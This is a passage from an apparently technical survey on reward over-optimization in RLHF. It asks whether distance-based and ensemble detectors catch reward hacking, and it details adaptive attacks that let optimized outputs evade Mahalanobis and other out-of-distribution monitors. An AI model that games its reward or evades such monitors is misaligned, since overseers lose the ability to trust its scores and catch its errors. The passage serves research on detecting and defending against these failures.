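Pikus and colleagues also tried to detect the scrambling with an *energy score*, a method from image classification that needs only a model's outputs, not its internal activations. A classifier computes one number per class, and an image that resembles none of the classes tends to get low numbers for all of them. Pikus and colleagues treated the two responses in a pair as the classes. With scores $r_0$ and $r_1$, the energy is

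$$E = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right).$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.31, and scores of −3 and −4 give a much higher energy of 2.69. The reward model's confidence is the same in both cases because the scores differ by one point each time. The energy score detected heavy scrambling more easily than light scrambling, and scrambled responses more easily than scrambled prompts.

This success doesn't carry over to exploits. The energy is always within 0.69 of the negative of the higher score, so a high energy mostly means that both responses scored badly. That works for scrambled summaries if the reward model gives them low scores, as it should. But an exploit's inflated score lowers the energy. For example, a pair with scores of 10 and 1 has an energy of −10. Responses therefore look more ordinary on this measure as a policy pushes their scores up.

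Energies may not be comparable between prompts. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well but lower the energy by 5.

### Tokens that the reward model's data lack

Responses that a policy writes during training provide a closer test of over-optimization. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on its labels for 30,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized a 7-billion-parameter policy, Alpaca-7B, against the smaller models.

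Dai and colleagues measured familiarity one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each small reward model also learned to predict the next token in its own training responses. They count a token as *supported* if its predicted probability is above 0.0001, and a response as unsupported if it contains even one unsupported token. This is a density estimate, not a distance between representations, but it also tests whether unfamiliarity predicts mis-scoring.

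The share of unsupported responses rose during training. Dai and colleagues paired each of the policy's responses with the starting policy's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the small reward model picked the same winner as the large one. In three runs, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of the pairs with supported responses and 58% to 62% of the pairs with unsupported ones. Accuracy on supported responses was about the same as on the reward model's ordinary test data.

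This is good evidence that errors become more common away from the training data, but the connection is weak. Suppose half of the pairs contain unsupported responses. With the average accuracies of 74% and 60%, an alarm for unsupported responses would catch 61% of the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, but it would also flag 45% of the pairs it ranks correctly.

Response length may explain some of the connection. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, a 100-token response has a 10% chance of containing an unsupported token, and a 500-token response has a 39% chance. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, responses grew almost to the maximum length, which would raise the share of unsupported responses even if the wording stayed equally familiar. The accuracies also combine responses from the whole run, and unsupported responses are more common late in training, when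 the policy has had more time to find errors of any kind. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of similar length from the same training step would separate these explanations.

A response can also be strange as a whole even when each of its tokens is familiar. Language models usually give a high probability to repeating a phrase that has already appeared several times, so a response that repeats one sentence twenty times might contain no unsupported tokens.

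### Penalizing only the unsupported tokens

Dai and colleagues turned the measure into a training method called *behavior-supported policy optimization* (BSPO). Reinforcement learning often uses a value function, which predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn. The policy learns to choose tokens that lead to higher values. BSPO trains the value function with a target of −15 after any unsupported token and the ordinary target otherwise.

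Unlike InfoRM's distance penalty, BSPO does not penalize a typical response whose tokens are all supported. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The proof requires knowing exactly which tokens have zero probability in the training data. A language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the threshold of 0.0001 is an approximation.

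Under BSPO, both the score and the true reward kept rising with all three sizes of reward model. Most of the alternatives over-optimized, including ordinary reinforcement learning and ensembles of four reward models. Runs with a KL penalty over-optimized at smaller KL divergences from the starting policy than BSPO reached without over-optimizing. This suggests that closeness to the reward model's data matters more than closeness to the starting policy. Unsupported tokens stayed rare under BSPO, as expected, because the method penalizes them directly.

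"True reward" here means only the large reward model's score. If the large model overrates long answers, the small models trained on its labels learn to do the same, and the resulting long answers don't count as errors in the experiment. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO assumes the reward model has learned people's preferences well, and that if it hasn't, the policy could also learn the wrong behavior.

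### Exploits made of ordinary material

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to optimization that pushes policies into regions where the evaluator had little training data. They also say that reward hacking most commonly amplifies surface features such as length, formatting and flattery. Those features are common in ordinary responses.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured how reward models respond to five of them. A language model rewrote responses to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which response was better. One vague response to a question about exercise read "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."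 The other response explained that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and diabetes risk.

Model preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features. For vagueness and technical jargon, four reward models' preferences conflicted with people's more than half the time. Lists caused the fewest conflicts, about 15%, because people often liked them too. Across the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated with human preference at −0.12 and with a strong reward model's preference at +0.36.

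The training data partly explains this. When only one of two training responses used a structured format such as a list, people chose that one 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from these choices to favor structure in general. It learns this from typical training examples, so responses that exploit the preference need not be far from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure distances, but their rewritten responses are fluent answers to ordinary questions.

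The problem persists in stronger reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five in *One Bias After Another* (2026), including the leader of a widely used benchmark. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A policy optimized against these models could score higher by dropping honest expressions of doubt, and its answers would then sound like many confident, correct ones in the training data.

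Fein and colleagues also compared incorrect answers to math problems with short and wordy versions of the correct answers, which averaged 171 and 477 words. The OpenAssistant model that Pikus and colleagues had used did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

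A distance score is likely to miss length bias because ordinary answers vary so much in length. Suppose ordinary answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 100, and one direction in the representation encodes length. A 477-word answer is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, which adds about 8 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. In 128 dimensions, the squared distance of ordinary answers has a standard deviation of about 16.

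Developers may be able to remove a known bias without measuring distance. Fein and colleagues subtracted the average representation of short answers from that of wordy ones, then removed each response's component along the resulting direction. This reduced the length bias without noticeably lowering accuracy. The method also worked for hedging, but not for sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect the optimizer toward another.

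Style and quality also conflict in unrewritten responses from real conversations. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one of its tests from public human comparisons, keeping pairs in which people rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted.

### When single responses are ordinary and the batch is not

Over-optimization can make an ordinary feature far too common. When Eisenstein and colleagues optimized policies on helpfulness prompts, about half of the outputs were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the preference data. On a summarization task, the summaries doubled in length.

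Lists, like the sycophantic answers in InfoRM's case, are too common in ordinary responses to count as outliers, so MOP could stay near 1% throughout. The change would still be obvious in a batch of 1,000 responses, which would contain about 500 lists instead of 80. A detector that compares a batch's average representation with the reference mean could detect this change without being designed to look for lists. AdvPO's penalty on the average embedding has this advantage.

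The comparison shows that the policy has changed, but not that it has become worse, because people might want more lists, at least up to a point.

### Why an ensemble can agree on an error

Disagreement among several reward models doesn't depend on distance, so it might catch errors on ordinary responses. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-N sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models with different pretraining seeds reached 90%, and one whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3%.

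Ensembles helped, but the shift toward lists and long summaries happened with the ensemble as well as with its members. In one example, all members gave a good score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses such cases. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent. Then the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement are

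$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

The shared error appears only in the first formula. For four judges with $\text{Var}(c) = 1$ and $\text{Var}(u) = 0.2$, the average error has a variance of 1.05 and the expected disagreement is 0.15. For four judges with no shared error and $\text{Var}(u) = 1$, the variance is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.75. The second group disagrees five times as much, but its average is much more accurate.

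No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If they all overrate a response by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better and they had made no shared error. Telling these cases apart requires outside information about quality or further assumptions.

In a test with real models, averaging four judges reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would. The test may overstate how much error the judges share, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by the other four. In another test, on grade-school math problems with exactly checked answers, averaging five judges raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over single judges, and penalizing disagreement was not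 reliably better than a plain average. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so the result may not apply to better policies.

Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on math problems. They rewarded it according to the probability that four evaluators would answer "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. The evaluators were the Qwen model being trained and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy rose, then collapsed while the average reward kept rising, because the model had found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. In a version where the model was its own evaluator, showing the evaluator the correct answer for only 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse.

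*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing against a growing ensemble approaches the best achievable true reward if the members are unbiased. It notes that members tuned from the same base model may develop correlated errors, which limit the gain.

Eisenstein and colleagues think that ensembles fail because the policy's responses move far from the training data, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way. If they are right, a distance score would complement an ensemble, because it could flag those responses even when every member agrees. But neither disagreement nor distance would reveal an error that all members learned from common responses, such as a preference for confident answers.

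### A claim that hacking increases closer to the data

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, hacking seems to increase as distance falls, the opposite of the expected relationship, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a policy on human preferences, with increasingly strong penalties for moving away from its starting point. They then optimized each version against an ensemble of three reward models. As the penalty increased, the average cosine distance from the reward model's training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while their measure of hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then 145.8.

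The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between the penalty and hacking, with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value can't be that low with only three conditions. Two of the six possible orders of three values are perfectly increasing or decreasing, so the exact two-sided p-value is 1/3.

Sahoo and colleagues also contradict themselves about distance. In a diagram and in their conclusion, they attribute the hacking to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, but their measurements place those responses closer to it. According to the published procedure, they measured the distances before optimizing against the reward models. The distances therefore describe the policies' starting points and can't show whether the hacked responses were near the training distribution or far from it.

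The measure of hacking also has problems. It adds up the periods in which the normalized score exceeds the normalized true reward, but the score minus the reward was negative for most of training. Sahoo and colleagues interpret the negative values as the score overestimating true performance, although by their definition negative values mean the score underestimates it.

### Near or far, well scored or mis-scored

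A distance alarm is useful to the extent that responses far from the training data are mis-scored more often than near ones. Both near and far responses can be scored correctly or mis-scored, and all four combinations occur or could easily occur.

| | Score about right | Score much too high |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the reference set** | A clear, correct answer in the usual style gets a high score. | A vague answer about exercise gets a higher score than a specific one. |
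| **Far from the reference set** | A correct answer that uses an unusual method gets a high score. | A meaningless string of text gets a high score. |

The alarm is meant to catch responses that are both far from the training data and mis-scored. These include the hacked responses that Miao and colleagues found as outliers in InfoRM's latent space. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) gives a more extreme example, meaningless text that fools reward models. Randomly scrambled text can be just as far away and still get the low score it deserves, so an optimizer's search for high scores matters as well as distance.

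Mis-scored responses that are close to the training data don't set off the alarm. Examples are the vague answer about exercise and an invented citation that is indistinguishable from a real one in a reward model's embedding.

Responses that are far from the reference set but scored accurately cause false alarms, and some of these responses are good. Suppose a user asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. Most answers in the reference set use the formula for an arithmetic series. A new response instead starts with one square tile and adds an L-shaped border of 3 tiles, then one of 5, and so on. Each border makes the next larger square, so the first 100 odd numbers make a 100 × 100 square of 10,000 tiles. This answer is correct and perhaps easier to understand than the formula, and the reward model may well give it an appropriately high score. A distance alarm could still flag it because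 few reference answers resemble it.

The reward model could also underrate such an answer. Fein and colleagues found that reward models systematically reward or penalize responses based on how closely their style matches that of particular language models. If the tile argument had already lost points for its style, a distance penalty would lower its score further.

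## Image detectors against an attacker who knows of them

A distance alarm has to work on the outputs that an optimizer finds, and an adaptive optimizer searches for exploits that seem ordinary. The experiments on reward models barely searched for such exploits. Researchers have searched for them in image classifiers since at least 2017, because a human attacker has an obvious reason to get past a detector. The search is also easier with images, because an attacker with a copy of the network can compute how each pixel affects the label and the distance score, and adjust all the pixels at once.

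### Images that only the classifier recognizes

The usual attack on a classifier changes an image too little for people to notice but enough to change the label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, instead alters an image until people can't recognize it, while the classifier keeps the original label. This attack is closer to over-optimization. The classifier's confidence corresponds to the reward model's score, people's ability to recognize the image corresponds to true reward, and the altered image can end up very far from the original.

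The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of objects, and ResNet-18, a standard classifier. Each attack starts from a photograph that ResNet-18 labels correctly and repeats two steps 60 times.

1. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in the original label.
2. If the image is still closer to the original than a set minimum, push it out to that distance.

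The distance is Euclidean, computed over all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. At a distance of 16, the change is about as large as the image content itself. The table gives percentages for minimum distances from 1 to 16, with each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images.

| Minimum distance from the original | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 88 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
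| Classifier's accuracy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Detection rate, confidence or energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection rate, Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The confidence detector flags images for which the classifier's highest class probability is low, and the energy detector flags images to which the classifier gives low scores for every class. Both were bound to do badly because the attack raises the classifier's confidence. The energy score for pairs of responses has the same weakness.

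Mahalanobis distance, computed on the classifier's last hidden layer, flagged every altered image, including those at a distance of 1, which people recognized as easily as unaltered photographs. The score therefore detected that someone had altered the image, not that the image had become unrecognizable. It was less sensitive to unfamiliar subjects than to the attack, flagging only 70% of ordinary photographs of house numbers.

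The distance score did not reliably predict which images a second classifier, VGG-11, could still recognize. At a pixel distance of 2.5, the images VGG-11 recognized tended to have lower distance scores, with an AUROC of 0.73. At 16, the relationship had reversed slightly, with an AUROC of 0.39.

A nearest-neighbor detector based on cosine similarity flagged none of the altered images, although nearest neighbors had beaten Mahalanobis distance in the comparison by Sun and colleagues. The altered images' feature vectors evidently pointed in much the same directions as those of ordinary images. The Mahalanobis detector may have flagged them because the vectors were unusually long, or because they deviated slightly in directions where ordinary images hardly vary.

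Five people made 260 judgements, but only 12 were at a distance of 16, and one of those was correct. There are too few judgements to estimate accuracy precisely at any one distance, but the fall from 88% to 8% is much too large to be chance. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, also recognized only 24% of the most heavily altered images.

Borji repeated the oblivious attack on larger photographs from ImageNet, using a much deeper classifier. Mahalanobis distance again detected almost 100% of the altered images, while confidence and energy detected none. The photographs came from only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With all 1,000, ordinary images would cover more of the feature space, and the altered ones might stand out less.

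### Adding the distance to the attack

An adaptive attacker can include the detector in the quantity being minimized:

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\, d(x'),$$

where $d(x')$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the altered image and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The loss is low when the classifier is confident in the original label. Borji ran this attack on ResNet-18 at a pixel distance of about 12 and measured detection in two ways. One detector was the one under attack. The other read the same layer of ResNet-18, but its mean and covariance came from different images. All figures except the weights are percentages.

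| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Images that kept their label | Detection, attacked detector | Detection, second detector | Detection, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.03 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even the smallest weight eliminated detection without putting the attacker at any disadvantage. This contradicts the second claim behind distance alarms, that an optimizer can't move exploits close to the reference set without lowering its score or searching much longer.

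The attack fails at large weights because it focuses too much on lowering the distance and too little on getting the right label. With a weight of 1, its success rate is 11%, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. The attacker can avoid this failure just by trying a smaller weight, since the images found with $\lambda = 0.01$ have both a low distance and the right label.

Borji reports how recognizable the images were only for the oblivious attack, which leaves an important gap in the experiment. The adaptive images are just as far from the originals in pixels, but Borji also points out that pixel distance is an unreliable measure of what people can see. Pulling the features back toward ordinary values might have made the images somewhat more recognizable. If so, letting them through would have been partly correct. Showing the adaptive images to people would settle this.

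Borji concludes from the second detector that an attacker only needs to know that a feature-distance detector is in use, not its parameters. But two large samples of the same kind of images give nearly the same mean and covariance, and the attacker still needed ResNet-18 to compute the gradients. A harder test would use a detector based on features from a different network. At a distance of 12, only 50% of the images from the oblivious attack kept their label on VGG-11, so the effects of an attack don't fully carry over between networks. An attacker who also had the other network could include it in the objective.

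Adding detectors to the same network did not help much. When the attack targeted only the last hidden layer, a detector on an earlier layer still caught 22% of the images. When it targeted both layers, all the Mahalanobis detectors caught 0%, and every image kept its label. The attack also worked on a version of ResNet-18 trained to resist small alterations.

One detector, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, also flagged none of the adaptive images when its threshold was set on new images. With its original threshold it flagged all of them, but it also flagged 77% of new ordinary images. That threshold was set on the same images used to estimate the covariance matrices, and a covariance matrix fits those images too closely. For example, if the covariance of 512 normally distributed features is estimated from 1,000 images, the squared distances of those images average about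 512, while those of new images average about 1,050.

The detector was weaker on a small vision transformer, a network with the same basic architecture as language models. Before the attacker adapted to it, the detector flagged 43% of the altered images at a distance of about 12 and 50% at 16. When the attacker added the distance to its objective with a weight of 0.001, detection fell to 0% and every image kept its label. Larger weights reduced the attacker's success more than on ResNet-18, to 66% at a weight of 0.02. So the perfect detection of oblivious attacks depended on the architecture. This transformer had only 1.8 million parameters, and the result may not apply to large ones.

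### Why different images can have the same features

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512. If an attacker changes the pixels by a small amount $\delta$, the features change by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix with 512 rows and 3,072 columns. Small pixel changes in at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent directions therefore leave the features almost unchanged. The attacker can take a small step in one of these directions, recompute $J$, and repeat until the image looks completely different.

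Suppose a network takes images with two pixels and computes a single feature, $z = x_1 + x_2$. Ordinary images lie near (0.5, 0.5), and their features have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The image (1, 0) looks very different from them, but its feature is exactly 1, so its distance score is zero. More reference images or a better covariance estimate wouldn't help, because the detector receives the same feature value for (1, 0) as for (0.5, 0.5).

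The attacker can find such images because the distance is differentiable. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared distance with respect to the pixels is

$$2 J^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

The image (1, 0.4) has a feature of 1.4 and a distance of 4. The gradient is 80 for both pixels, so the attacker should lower both equally. Lowering each by 0.2 gives (0.8, 0.2), which has a distance of zero. In a real network, one backward pass computes the gradient for all the pixels, as in ordinary training.

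Shared features are harmful only if the network has discarded something that matters. If a classifier ignored only the background, two images with the same features would still show the same object, and a detector would not need to tell them apart. The argument from dimensions shows that different images can share features, but not that an unrecognizable image can share features with a good photograph. Whether it can depends on what the network learned, which is why the lack of a human test of the adaptive images matters.

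Reward models have the same problem when an invented citation and a real one get the same embedding. AdvPO's error bound avoids it only by assuming that the embedding almost completely determines true reward.

### Earlier detectors and the attacks that broke them

Borji's result is a familiar one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors of slightly altered images and got past all of them. They tested attackers who didn't know about the detector, those who knew its type but not its parameters, and those who knew everything about it.

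One of the detectors estimated the density of ordinary images in the classifier's last hidden layer and flagged images in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it, because 80% of the altered images had a higher estimated density than the originals. It worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density to the attack. Evading the detector then required changes almost twice as large, which people could begin to notice. The attacker didn't need the detector's data, since a density estimate from a separate 5% of the training images worked just as well.

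Another detector looked for unusual variation in the directions where ordinary images vary least, which also give Mahalanobis distance much of its power. It worked on MNIST because the attacks had put faint gray in the digits' blank borders, where pixels are nearly always zero. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank borders, the difference between attacked and ordinary images disappeared. The missing hash signs in the experiments on caution raise the same concern, that a detector may be picking up a trivial feature of the data.

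Carlini and Wagner also tested a detector that compares a batch of images with a batch of ordinary ones. It didn't detect 100 altered MNIST images or even 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images, although batches should be easier to judge than single images. A batch helps only if the statistic is sensitive to what has changed, and these attacks changed each image very little.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* appeared a year later and made Mahalanobis distance a standard method. It combines the distances from several layers with logistic regression. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), assigning images to the nearest class mean classified them about as well as the network's own output, which supports the assumption that each class follows a normal distribution. To improve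 detection, the method first changes the image slightly along the gradient that lowers its distance, and an attacker would follow the same gradient much further.

Larger networks improved detection but not resistance to attack. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) used a large vision transformer to distinguish two sets of similar photographs. An attack that changed each color value by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.98 to 0.41, so the detector tended to rank foreign images as more ordinary than the ordinary ones. With relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the ordinary images, the AUROC fell less, from 0.97 to 0.72.

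That advantage disappeared under a stronger attack. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, allowed changes of up to 8/255 and averaged the results over eight sets of foreign images. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images.

| Detector | No attack | Attack on foreign images | Attack on ordinary images | Attack on both |
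|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.136 | 0.000 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.951 | 0.446 | 0.427 | 0.025 |
| Mahalanobis distance, robust classifier | 0.789 | 0.586 | 0.572 | 0.369 |
| Adversarially trained discriminator | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.837 | 0.693 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that the detector scored every altered ordinary image as more foreign than every altered foreign image. This requires an attacker who also makes ordinary images look foreign, which someone might do to flood reviewers with false alarms. A policy trying to get exploits past the detector gains nothing from this, so the relevant comparison for over-optimization is the attack on foreign images alone, where Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance.

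### Detectors built to resist attack

The last row of that table describes a detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues designed to withstand attacks. Its features come from a classifier trained on altered images. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell ordinary images from foreign ones. Before each training step, an attack alters both kinds to be as misleading as possible. A third network supplies additional artificial examples of foreign features.

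This clearly helped. The discriminator kept an AUROC of 0.862 under attack, even though Azizmalayeri and colleagues gave the attacker 100 steps against it and 10 against the others. But that may be too low for an alarm that must rarely go off on ordinary outputs. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.862 corresponds to a detection rate of about 22% at a false positive rate of 1%. Without an attack, its AUROC of 0.943 corresponds to about 46%.

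Certified detectors come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a given limit, however thorough its search, can push the score past a certain value. GOOD, for example, uses interval bounds. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take and computes the resulting range at every layer, which gives an upper bound on the classifier's confidence for foreign images.

GOOD's proof covers only small changes in pixel values, so an attacker can get around it by making other kinds of changes. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) used an image generator to search for the realistic pictures of house numbers that each detector rated most ordinary. GOOD's AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.515. Just rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing existing pictures lowered it to 0.565.

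This limitation is more serious for over-optimization than for ordinary attacks on images. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter may have to keep it looking the same, but a policy can write a completely different response. In Borji's experiments, the classifier trained to resist small alterations correctly labeled 45% of slightly altered images, compared with 0% for the ordinary classifier. It was no better than the ordinary classifier against large alterations, and the oblivious attack succeeded every time.

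### A detection rate of 85% "at worst"

Some detectors seem to do well even against attackers who know about them. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) record how far, and roughly in which direction, each block of a network's layers moves an image's representation. They use a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to detect abnormal movements. They also regularize the network during training so that it moves the representations of ordinary images in more similar ways.

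Karkar and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on altered images that fooled the classifier but not the detector. In the first, the attacker saw only whether the detector flagged an image and could make up to 10,000 queries. In the second, the attacker used queries to find feature values the detector would accept, then looked for an image with those features. On the regularized network, the first attack got 6.8% of the images past the detector and the second got 14%. Since the detector had caught nearly all the altered images before these attacks, they conclude that detection drops to 85% at worst.

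Their own results include a slightly worse case, in which the first attack got 16.5% of the images through on the ordinary network. That would leave a detection rate of about 82%.

A failed attack shows only that one particular search did not find a way past the detector. The detector's true worst-case performance can be no better than its performance against the strongest attack tried, and it can be much worse. For example, Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that switches off random parts of the network and flags images whose labels are unstable. Their first adaptive attack failed on 60% of the images. Its objective was badly scaled for gradient descent, and after they rewrote it, the attack succeeded against the same detector 98% of the time.

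The attacks by Karkar and colleagues also seem to have been too weak. Their first attack got only 25.7% of images past a Mahalanobis detector on the ordinary network and 12.9% on the regularized one, while Borji's attack got every image through. The comparison isn't exact, because Karkar and colleagues fed the Mahalanobis distances into a random forest and their attacker had to make the classifier choose a wrong label. But if their results badly underestimate how easy it is to evade a Mahalanobis detector, they probably also underestimate how easy it is to evade their own detector.

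A random forest's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. This makes evasive images harder to find but doesn't reduce their number. Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for random forests would probably do better, and that they attacked a simpler version of the detector than the one that performed best.

### Robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

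Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a way to judge such claims without running another attack. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for a given image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr proves that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

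1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

For example, suppose images are points on a line, a photograph of a cat is at 0, and the detector is robust at distance 4. An attacker moves the photograph to 2, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches all images within 2 of that point, from 0 to 4. It will find an accepted image, because the detector accepts the original at 0. Any other accepted image in this range is within 4 of the original, so its label must also be "cat".

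If the attacker moved the photograph to 3 instead, the search would run from 1 to 5. The detector might reject everything from 1 to 4 and label the image at 5 "dog". This is why the guarantee covers only half the distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ if it rejects any image that has a differently labeled image within $\varepsilon/2$.

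Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The published results for the 2018 Mahalanobis method implied at least 81% robust accuracy for color changes of up to 20/255. The theorem would then guarantee a classifier with 81% accuracy for changes of up to 10/255, but the best classifier at the time reached 59%. Either the detector contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, or stronger attacks would defeat it. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

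The theorem does not prove that robust detectors are impossible. People can recognize slightly altered photographs, so robust classifiers presumably can exist. The classifier in the proof is extremely slow, because its second step is a search problem with no known efficient solution. Slow robust classifiers may be much easier to build than fast ones, which would make a good detector less surprising. Tramèr doubts that they are easier, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by training data rather than computing power, and turning a detector into a classifier requires no additional data.

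Certified results, which don't depend on the strength of an attack, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier reached 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4/255, and the best certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255. With both limits doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

The theorem applies only to alarms meant to catch every misleading alteration within some distance of the original image. It isn't evidence against using an alarm on an optimizer that is unaware of it, and it doesn't cover images as far from the originals as Borji's.

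The argument extends to text if we count changed words, but only when the changes don't affect the correct verdict. This condition doesn't always hold when judging correctness, since changing "100" to "50" can make a right answer wrong. It does hold for changes that preserve an answer's quality, such as harmless rewording. An alarm that caught every reward-model error caused by up to 20 such changes could be turned into a slow judge that resists up to 10 of them. Building that alarm would be nearly as hard as building a judge that rewording doesn't fool.

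### What carries over to text

Borji's attack can't be applied directly to written responses because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. The gradient of the distance gives a direction in which to move a word's vector, but the new vector may not match any actual word, so an optimizer has to try real responses. Borji thinks it is less obvious how to construct large alterations of this kind for text, but that they plausibly exist.

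The argument from dimensions is also weaker for short text responses. A CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits to store, while 512 features stored as 16-bit numbers take 8,192, so some images must have exactly the same features. A response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 1,660 bits, while a layer with 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536, so in principle every short response could have its own representation. But an exploit only has to fall within the detector's threshold, not match an ordinary response exactly, and a threshold that passes 99% of ordinary responses has to accept a large region of representation space.

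Reinforcement learning usually doesn't compute gradients through the reward model or the detector. It gets one number for each response, and if the detector is only a tripwire, that number contains no information about the distance. If the distance is part of the reward, the image experiments suggest that one number can be enough to evade the detector. In the search by Yoon and colleagues, the optimizer received only the detector's score. It made random changes to the generator's 64 input numbers, usually kept those that lowered the score, and took the best picture from 2,000 steps. This lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.993 to 0.169. Changing only the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of existing pictures lowered it to 0.484.

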